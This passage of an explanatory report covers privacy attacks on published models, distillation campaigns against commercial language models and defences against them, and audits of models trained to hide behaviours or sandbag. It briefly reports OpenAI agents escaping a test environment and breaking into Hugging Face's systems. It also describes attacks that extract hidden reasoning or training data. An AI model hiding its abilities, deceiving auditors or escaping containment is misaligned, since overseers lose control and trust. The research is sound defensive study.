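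In *LeakBoost*, Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) use the parameters to turn random noise into an image that produces nearly the same activity inside the network as the candidate image does. They then run an existing membership test on the new image. This raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. The gain was concentrated in tests that use gradients, which suggests that earlier white-box attacks left much of the available information unused.

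*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still takes the older view that black-box attacks are nearly as good as attacks that use the parameters. It cites the 2019 argument and adds that real attackers seldom have the parameters. That last reason doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download.

### Rebuilding a training set from a forest

*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest privacy argument against publishing tree-based models. Scikit-learn, a popular software library, stores in each node of a tree the number of training records of each class that reached it. Anyone who gets the forest also gets these counts and can use them as clues to reconstruct the training records.

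Suppose the lender trained two small trees on the same three borrowers and published them with their counts:

| Tree | Leaf | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | High debt | 0 | 1 |
| First | Low debt, high income | 1 | 0 |
| First | Low debt, low income | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Long in job | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Short in job, high income | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Short in job, low income | 1 | 0 |

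Only one borrower defaulted, so that person had high debt, according to the first tree, and a high income and a short time in the job, according to the second. The other two had low debt. One of them had a low income and had been in the job a short time. The first tree shows that exactly one of these two had a high income, so it must be the one who had been in the job a long time. The attacker now has all three records, although neither tree tests all three features.

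With 100 records and dozens of trees, this is too much to do by hand, so Ferry and colleagues use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of rules. The unknowns are every record's features and the leaf it reaches in each tree. The rules are that the leaf counts must match and that each record must pass the tests on the way to its leaf. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, but the solver worked on most of the forests they tried.

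Many forests also use bagging, which trains each tree on a random sample of the records, so some records appear several times and others not at all. Many different data sets can then fit the counts, and the solver looks for the most likely one.

Ferry and colleagues tested the attack on the COMPAS and Adult data and on credit-card records from Taiwan, after converting every feature to yes-or-no answers. Most of the training sets had 100 records. Without bagging, the attack recovered every answer from the deepest forests. This took less than two minutes on average for forests of 100 trees trained on COMPAS data. The attack also recovered 1,500 COMPAS records without error in about two hours. With bagging, it recovered about 90% to 95% of the answers, compared with 74% to 79% for random guesses matched to the real records as favourably as possible. For the largest bagged forests trained on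 the credit-card data, the solver usually found no solution within its time limit.

Unlike many membership tests, the attack doesn't depend on overfitting, and a forest that predicts badly can leak just as much. For numerical features, the attack recovers only a range between two cut-offs. An owner could make the attack harder by publishing each leaf's majority class instead of its counts. The forest would then decide by votes instead of averaged probabilities, which may reduce its accuracy somewhat. Ferry and colleagues left attacks without counts to later work.

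Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what the owner publishes. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) attacked forests protected this way, with random noise added to the counts. At noise levels that practitioners commonly consider protective, the attack on forests of ten medium-depth trees got 7% to 16% of the COMPAS answers wrong, compared with 21% for guessing. They say that the only forests to resist completely predicted no better than always giving the same answer, although their detailed results include a few exceptions. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the size of the training set. *TimberStrike* (2025) extends reconstruction to boosted trees, which correct one another's errors, in systems where several organisations train a model together without pooling their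 data.

A forest of 100 deep trees is not an interpretable model, however. The attack gets its information from the overlap between trees, and a single readable tree has no such overlap. In Gorgé and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS, the attack did no better than guessing against one tree of depth three, even with very little noise, but its error fell to 9% with five such trees. The splits in these trees were chosen at random, so an ordinary tree might reveal more. The lender's four parameters reveal even less, because many different sets of borrowers could have produced them.

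Reconstructing training data from neural networks is possible but more limited. Golbari and colleagues cite work by Haim and colleagues that recovered dozens of training images almost perfectly from a network's parameters. Such attacks have so far worked only on simple networks trained on at most a few thousand examples.

### What explanations reveal about training records

Even if an owner keeps the parameters secret, explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Shokri and colleagues on gradient-based explanations. The variance of the numbers in an explanation partly separated training records from others, because the variance depends on where the record lies relative to the decision boundary. A test that used the whole explanation did slightly better.

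In the loan model, the gradient of the probability is about (0.47, −0.71, 0.24) for the applicant with a probability of 0.38 and about (0.10, −0.14, 0.05) for one with a probability of 0.95. Models tend to be more certain about records they were trained on, so a gradient whose entries are small and vary little hints that the record was in the training data. In this model, the variance of the entries adds nothing for an attacker who already sees the probability, but it matters if the lender returns only labels with its explanations.

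Counterfactuals can leak private data in a similar way, since a record that the model has learned well may lie farther from the decision boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to test whether that person was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that this test reached an AUC of 0.679 on home-equity loan data with one method of generating counterfactuals, but stayed near chance in several settings on the Adult data and on diabetes records.

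In the best case, the test found 5.13% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of the candidates were in the training set, about 84% of those it flagged would be members. If only 1 in 100 were, that figure would fall to about 5%, and the attacker would learn little about anyone.

Naretto and colleagues found that a global surrogate, a simple model published to summarise a secret one, can reveal more about which records were in the training data than the original does, depending on how closely it copies the original and how much it overfits. A readable substitute therefore isn't necessarily safer to release. Its owners also can't limit the number of queries once it is public.

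Other explanations contain training data. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) attacked seven explanation methods, choosing only methods whose output includes at least one raw value from the training data. All seven allowed membership inference, and four allowed attackers to extract training data. One method justifies a decision by showing the most similar training records. Another draws a line on a chart for each training record. Because of how the methods were chosen, the result doesn't mean that every explanation leaks. An owner can avoid part of the problem by building explanations from artificial or public records.

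### Recovering a person's own inputs

Explanations can also expose someone who was never in the training data. SHAP reports each feature's share of a prediction as a Shapley value. In a linear model whose features vary independently, this is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The refused applicant with income 1, debt 0.5 and average job tenure would get Shapley values of 2, −1.5 and 0.

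Anyone who sees the report and knows the lender's weights, (2, −3, 1), can divide each number in the report by its weight to recover the applicant's income, debt and job tenure exactly. If the weights are secret, the attacker can first submit an invented applicant who is one unit above average in all three, and read the weights from that applicant's report.

For more complex models, Luo and colleagues trained a program to infer inputs from their Shapley values, using the values returned for inputs they had submitted themselves. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack worked on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and that important features were generally easier to recover. Toma and Kikuchi showed that the inputs to a linear regression can be recovered exactly when the Shapley values are exact.

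The attacker still has to get hold of another person's report. Limiting queries does little to prevent that, so the lender needs to protect stored reports as carefully as the applications. Leaving a sensitive feature out of the model may not keep it private either. Duddu and Boutet found that explanations could still reveal such a feature through correlated features.

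## How are today's commercial language models copied, and what do their makers hide?

Even when a company keeps a language model's parameters on its own servers, a rival can train another model on the answers the company sells. This method, called distillation, copies what a model can do without copying its parameters, so it works on models far too large for the attacks that recover exact weights. Developers call the original model the teacher and the rival's model the student. The student may have a different architecture from the teacher.

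"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used the word for training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. Commercial services don't reveal enough for that, so today's distillers collect the teacher's text output and train the student to predict it. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

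### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a rival, training a student model on the responses, asks such a model how much a borrower must repay after three years on a $12,000 loan at 5% simple interest. The answer, $13,800, teaches the student little, because the student can memorise it without learning the method. The reasoning shows that the interest is $600 a year, or $1,800 in total, and is added to the $12,000. A student that learns to write those steps can apply them to other loans. On hard problems the reasoning can be far longer than the answer, so each query gives the student much more to imitate, just as gradients gave attackers more information per query than labels did.

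Anthropic measured the difference using Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the model's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Training on summaries of the reasoning instead gave a score of 71.8%, as 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The student trained on summaries was still capable, although it may have had some of that ability before the distillation.

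OpenAI ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company trained copies of the same base model either on exact reasoning or on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The models trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher.

A student model can gain abilities beyond the subjects in its training data. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. It adds that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student. That is plausible, since coding sessions would contain few refusals to learn from.

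### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all Chinese developers, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three. The disclosed numbers of exchanges are:

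| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |

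The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. This comparison doesn't show how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The companies mostly reached it through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

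Some companies collected Claude's answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, the seventh company in the September report, bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, passed off the replies as its own Kimi model's, and kept at least some of them for training. One customer's requests contained working passwords for several Chinese companies' systems. Distillation can therefore expose the private data of people who never chose to deal with the teacher model's owner.

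OpenAI disclosed a distillation campaign against its models on September 30, 2026. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators sought what OpenAI calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it worked through a task. They got some of it without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Google had earlier reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

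Most of these details come from the companies that were copied, and only they and their partners can see the underlying records. Anthropic bases its accusations on internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI linked part of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

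On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about them. They also stressed that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

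### How much do rivals gain?

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers secure gains from each new generation of American models. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, argues that the worry is greater if models help to build their successors, because distillation then gives a rival a better starting position for later models as well as today's abilities.

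Lambert, writing in Interconnects about the February disclosure, was more sceptical. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data sets. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not consider distillation "a crucial factor" in what these companies can do after pretraining.

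One of his reasons is that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse, so using them well takes research. Another is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts at tasks. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

The September figures weaken part of this argument. At Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Rivals can also use a teacher model to support reinforcement learning without copying the teacher's attempts at the tasks. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop the environments in which Alibaba's models practise, and that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks and judge answers.

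Such uses also make the teacher's contribution harder to measure. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that much of what people call distillation involves several steps, which obscure the original model's effect. A developer might train a small data-processing model on a first batch of data from a commercial model, then use the small model to prepare data for the final one. Only the accused companies could run the clearest test, which would be to train the same model with and without the harvested material.

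Both American companies also have an interest in this dispute because they sell the models that rivals are copying, and Anthropic cites the copying campaigns to argue for chip export restrictions it already supported. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but a count of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the student model improved.

### What Anthropic changed

By September 2026, Claude was summarising its reasoning instead of showing it in full. In October, Anthropic described further defences, which 许 groups into three layers:

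| Layer | What changed |
|---|---|
| Access to reasoning | With two of the newest models, accounts created after August 31 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and one model's reasoning is usable only by the organisation that requested it. |
| Detection | A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. |
| Cost | Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic again charges for blocked requests. |

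Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens "extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower. The figure does not count final answers or summaries, which a copier can still collect, and it does not measure how good the resulting student models are. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises.

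The range is also wide. If a campaign of Alibaba's size lost 90% of its reasoning data, it would still collect the amount that 15 million exchanges used to supply, nearly as many as in all the February campaigns combined. If it lost 99%, it would collect the equivalent of 1.5 million exchanges.

Distillers can also move to another company's model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which had stronger safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defences.

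Measures against copying also burden legitimate developers, some of whom have to update software that relied on editing past conversations. The classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless requests, but an automated agent may send hundreds of requests in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were independent, an agent that sent 500 requests would have a 39% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, and its owner would pay for the blocked request. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers.

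In OpenAI's published internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. At the lower rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still succeed about 20 times, so OpenAI also needs to catch people who keep trying. 新智元 reports that the company bans between a few thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week.

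### What users lose when the reasoning is hidden

Hiding a model's reasoning also removes one way to check the model. O'Shei, who writes about software, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an agent is doing. He concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If an agent misreads an instruction and decides to delete a folder, someone reading its reasoning might stop it in time.

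Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives outside researchers of material. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that early research on reasoning models used the reasoning Gemini displayed until Google hid it, probably because it feared distillation. Researchers can still study the full reasoning of open-weight models, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

The developers' best argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent misuse as well as protecting their revenue. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that copying a leading model's abilities without its safety measures increases the risk of misuse. If a rival then releases the copy's weights, nobody can recall them. The strength of this argument depends on how much distillation contributes to rivals' models,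 which is still disputed. Users lose access to the full reasoning however that dispute is resolved.

Summaries are a compromise between showing a model's full reasoning and hiding it. A summary of the loan calculation might say that the model worked out the interest and added it to the amount borrowed, which the borrower can follow but can't use to check the rate. A summary of an agent's work might mention that it tidied some files but leave out its doubts about whether it was allowed to. A good summary could in principle withhold the exact steps a copier needs and keep the warning signs a supervisor mainly needs. To find out whether real summaries do this, developers would have to compare how often people catch a misbehaving agent from the summary and from the full text.

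Another option is to reword the reasoning so that people can read it but student models learn little from it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that instructing a language model to do the rewording had a strong effect, while the answers stayed correct and the text coherent. It also describes watermarks, hidden patterns that carry over into a student and can later show where its training data came from. But reworded reasoning can be clear and correct and still not be a faithful record of what the model wrote on its way to the answer, so an investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a folder, for example, needs the original.

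Developers can keep and read the original reasoning. Anthropic's newer models can also keep using their earlier reasoning within a conversation, although the customer sees only a summary. This preserves the model's performance and lets the company investigate incidents, but customers depend on the company to notice problems and tell them.

A person checking an agent may need only a few records of its full reasoning, while a distiller needs a great many, but a daily limit per account would not stop distillers. If every account could see 100 full records a day, the 24,000 accounts in the February campaigns could have collected 2.4 million a day. The limit would have to apply to verified people or organisations. Identities would need careful checking, because Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups.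 Outside researchers would probably apply for access to full reasoning through similar programmes.

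## When does openness help the defender?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Modern cryptographers follow this principle by publishing their designs and keeping only a key secret. They use "security by obscurity" to criticize people who rely on attackers not knowing how a system works.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They concede that hiding a design can help, because attackers must first work out how the system operates before looking for weaknesses. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it can give owners a false sense of security and keeps out people who would have found and reported flaws. Security researchers used to face legal threats for such reports. Many companies now pay for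 them, and the finder usually tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay.

AI companies have also sometimes benefited when researchers warned them about attacks. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google about their attack on the last layer of a language model, and both companies changed their interfaces. But Hall and colleagues point out that the terms of service of many AI products still forbid or discourage this kind of research.

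### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

Kerckhoffs's principle separates the design from the key, and a model's parameters could count as either. If they are part of the design, the model should stay secure even if they are published. If they are the key, the lender can publish the form of its formula and how it was trained, and keep the parameters 2, −3, 1 and −1 secret without violating the principle.

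Parameters make a poor key, however. An attacker can work out all the parameters of the lender's model from four replies, whereas a good cipher's output reveals nothing useful about its key. Users of a cipher can also replace a stolen key with an unrelated one, but if the lender retrained its model on similar loan records, it would get similar weights. An applicant who had learned to game the old model could probably game the new one. Separately trained neural networks share weaknesses too, which is why transfer attacks work. Retraining the largest models is also very expensive.

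Supporters of openness often cite the open-source software saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Once someone finds a bug, a programmer can usually fix it by changing some code. OpenAI and Google could respond to the last-layer attack this way because the flaw was in their interfaces. A flaw in the parameters may have no such patch. An image classifier's weakness to small changes in an image doesn't come from any particular line of code or any single weight. Adversarial training reduces the weakness without removing it, and usually makes the model less accurate. If the parameters are already public, people can also keep using the old version after an improved one is released.

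Finding a flaw that nobody can repair is still useful if it stops people from relying on the system. Hall and colleagues cite anonymised data as an example. Companies such as AOL and Netflix removed names from users' records and published them, but researchers still identified some of the people. No anonymisation technique proved perfect, so the flaw couldn't be patched. But organisations became more careful about what they released, and researchers developed differential privacy, which lets them state precisely how much protection it gives.

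### What auditors gain from the parameters

An auditor looks for flaws on behalf of customers, regulators or the public. If the lender's model contains the extra penalty on debts above 1, an auditor who sends the same four queries as the rival will miss it, but one who has the parameters can read it directly.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. Gradients help them find rare failures that ordinary tests miss, and fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden. Access to a model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor might suspect that a language model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or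 liberal, that is stronger evidence against the suspicion than a set of test conversations in which the problem didn't appear. Query-only tests are also weaker because a developer who knows them can correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and notes that the results of such testing show how the system would behave in practice. Testing the published parameters doesn't guarantee this, because a company can add filters to its own service or run a different version of the model.

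Several newer experiments test how much access to a model's internals helps. The researchers plant a rule or flaw in a model and measure how well an auditor, usually another language model, can find it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden decision trees. Some of the models had learned to explain their real rule, some had not learned to explain anything, and some gave a false explanation. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Its accuracy was:

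| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No training to explain | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

A faithful explanation was therefore at least as useful as access to the parameters. But an auditor who has only the explanation may not know whether it is faithful, and trusting a false one was worse than having none. The gradient methods helped whether the explanation was faithful, false or absent. When explanations were false or absent, auditors with only three decisions to learn from did about ten points better with RelP than with nothing extra. Other ways of reading the models' internals did not reliably help.

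In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results for white-box tools. They built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit them. An auditing agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied raw texts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered it by almost four percentage points.

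The agent's poor use of its tools was part of the problem. In one case, a tool showed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might do better with the same information.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that white-box tools helped, but that black-box methods did best. However, it counts as black-box some methods that ordinary services may not allow, such as having the model complete a half-written user message. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool likewise worked without the usual chat format. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use such methods freely, so comparing "white-box" with "black-box" tools can understate what auditors gain from published weights.

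How much openness helps also depends on which flaw the defender is looking for. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, had an agent audit 163 medical language models with planted biases. Three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias. Without these tools, the agent did best on models that mentioned the biased reason in their written reasoning.

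### When queries are enough

For small models, an auditor may learn nothing from the parameters that it couldn't learn from queries. In *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra audited networks that predicted deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, and the largest network had 38,401 weights. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. It did equally well whether its calculations could use the weights or only the network's predictions. When it had to read the weights without running calculations, it became unreliable once networks reached 3,457 weights.

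In another network, the training data left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six runs with the calculator. Liu and Yang add that a well-designed script did as well as the other language models they tried on this task, so an auditor of a small network may not need a language model.

Auditing through queries works on small networks because the answers reveal most of what the network computes, which is also why copying works. An audit of this kind relies on the owner answering honestly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what happens when a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They compared three audit tasks, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could send, and the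 size of the network that analysed the results.

An auditor estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups gained more from extra queries and computing than from seeing inside the model. Seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting swapped answers, and the network's early hidden layers helped most. To detect lies by large language models, the auditor needed to see one hidden layer, but seeing more layers sometimes made it worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lie.

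If the lender publishes its parameters, an auditor can run the model independently instead of relying on answers the lender could have swapped. The auditor would still have to check that the lender uses the same parameters for real applicants, perhaps by comparing the model's outputs with a sample of past decisions.

Some tests require more than queries. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. The auditors classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could also train the models. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) reports defects in two openly released models that approximate calculations for electricity grids. The testers compared trained and untrained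 versions of the same network and traced failures to particular input features, which required the weights and the exact data-processing steps.

### Giving auditors access without publishing

Most of these arguments support giving the parameters to auditors, which a company can do without releasing them publicly. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's programs on the model while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, or sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Any of these arrangements would help an attacker much less than a public release would.

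The company usually decides who gets access, which weakens this arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of leading models as very limited. Goyal and colleagues give the recent example of OpenAI's agents escaping a test environment and breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

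When the weights are public, a company can't restrict an investigation of the model in this way, but it also can't exclude attackers. A law that guaranteed access for independent auditors would therefore provide much of the benefit at less risk. However, only approved people could examine the model, so it would not get the large number of reviewers that the open-source saying describes.

### When people adapt to the rule

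Hall and colleagues identify a problem with openness that has no good parallel in computer security. Many models rely on proxies for what their owners care about, and publishing a proxy can make it easier to game, as with the debt ratio in credit scoring.

Researchers study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a decision rule, and Contestant sees the rule and can change the input at a cost. Jury wants decisions that are right for the original input. For a broad class of cost functions, the paper gives efficient ways to learn a rule whose error is close to the lowest possible. A decision-maker can therefore publish a rule that accounts for gaming in advance.

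Suppose the lender uses a single credit rating, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. People rated 0 or higher repay their loans, and the rest don't. Applicants can raise their ratings in ways that don't affect repayment, such as asking for higher credit limits. This takes effort, and a loan is worth enough to them that they will raise their ratings by up to 2 units to get one. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 0, everyone rated −2 or higher gets a loan, including many who won't repay. If it publishes a cut-off of 2, only people rated 0 or higher get a loan, so every decision is right. But reliable borrowers rated between 0 and 2 must then put effort into raising their ratings.

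Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens if the lender uses such a rule but keeps it secret. Applicants then have to guess the cut-off, for example from what happened to their friends. If ratings follow a normal distribution and the real cut-off is 2, small mistakes have these effects:

| Applicants' guess | What reliable borrowers rated below 2 do | Reliable borrowers refused, as a share of all applicants |
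|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Raise their ratings to 2.0 | 0% |
| 1.9 | Raise their ratings to 1.9, or do nothing if already there | 48% |
| 2.1 | Raise their ratings to 2.1, unless they are below 0.1 and give up | 4% |

A guess that is slightly too low causes many errors because everyone who relies on it stops just short of the cut-off. If half of the applicants guessed 1.9 and half guessed 2.1, the lender would wrongly refuse about 26% of all applicants. Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the lender's error rate the price of opacity. In their simulation with a similar set-up, this increase was about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and it stayed at about 30 points after 100 or more.

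They also give a general condition for when secrecy reduces accuracy. Let e be the lender's error rate when applicants know the rule, and let E be the share of applicants who get a different decision when they have to guess. Secrecy can correct at most a share e of the decisions, since no more than that were wrong. All the other changes, at least E − e, turn right decisions into wrong ones. Therefore

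price of opacity ≥ E − 2e

and secrecy makes the lender less accurate whenever E is more than twice e.

Ghalme and colleagues then simulated gaming by applicants, using about 20,000 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants learned from few examples and by about 4 points when they learned from 4,096. The experiment measured accuracy against the platform's own risk scores, not actual repayment.

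Creditworthy applicants with little information were harmed most. When applicants had few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved if they had known the rule. Nearly all of one user's contacts on the site's social network had been refused loans, so she wrongly concluded that she needed to change her application. The lender refused the changed application but would have approved the original.

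A secret rule is not always worse. The lender in the comparison set its cut-off for applicants who knew the rule. If secrecy discouraged everyone from gaming, a secret cut-off of 0 would be just as accurate and would save reliable borrowers the effort of gaming. The lender would need to predict how applicants would respond, but Ghalme and colleagues show that it could then learn a suitable rule. They also found cases in which secrecy happened to reduce errors.

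Owners also can't count on a rule staying secret. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret score. Applicants who learn part of a rule this way may still guess wrong, as in the table.

In the game that Fenaux and colleagues studied, by contrast, disclosure could never help the owner, because every gain for the attacker was a loss for the owner. A lender wants reliable applicants to succeed, so their mistakes hurt it too, but a spam filter's owner wants spammers to guess wrong.

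### Gaming and real improvement

Publishing a rule has a further benefit if it encourages real improvements, such as paying off debt. In the basic model of strategic classification, nothing an applicant does affects repayment, so every change counts as gaming. Ghalme and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan that drops this assumption and lets people improve the outcome itself through effort.

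A lender that keeps its weight on debt secret may therefore lose customers who would have paid off debt if they had known how much it mattered. For the debt ratio, the lender can stop using the feature or raise its cut-off to allow for gaming. Publishing the rule can also help the lender tell which features cause repayment and which are only signs of reliability. If applicants raise their ratings after publication but don't repay more often, the rating was only a sign. Ghalme and colleagues mention a related finding by Bechavod and others that attempts to game a rule can help its owner discover which features cause the outcome.

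### Can a model be easier to understand and harder to fool?

Some training methods appear to make a model both more robust and easier to interpret, which would reduce the conflict between openness and security. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients*, trained image classifiers to

minimise loss + λ × (sum of the squared entries of the loss's gradient)

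where the gradient is taken with respect to the input and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets. The penalty discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes in the image. These networks resisted adversarial examples made for other models. When an attack did fool them, people found the mistakes more reasonable, and the gradients were easier to understand as reasons for the model's answers.

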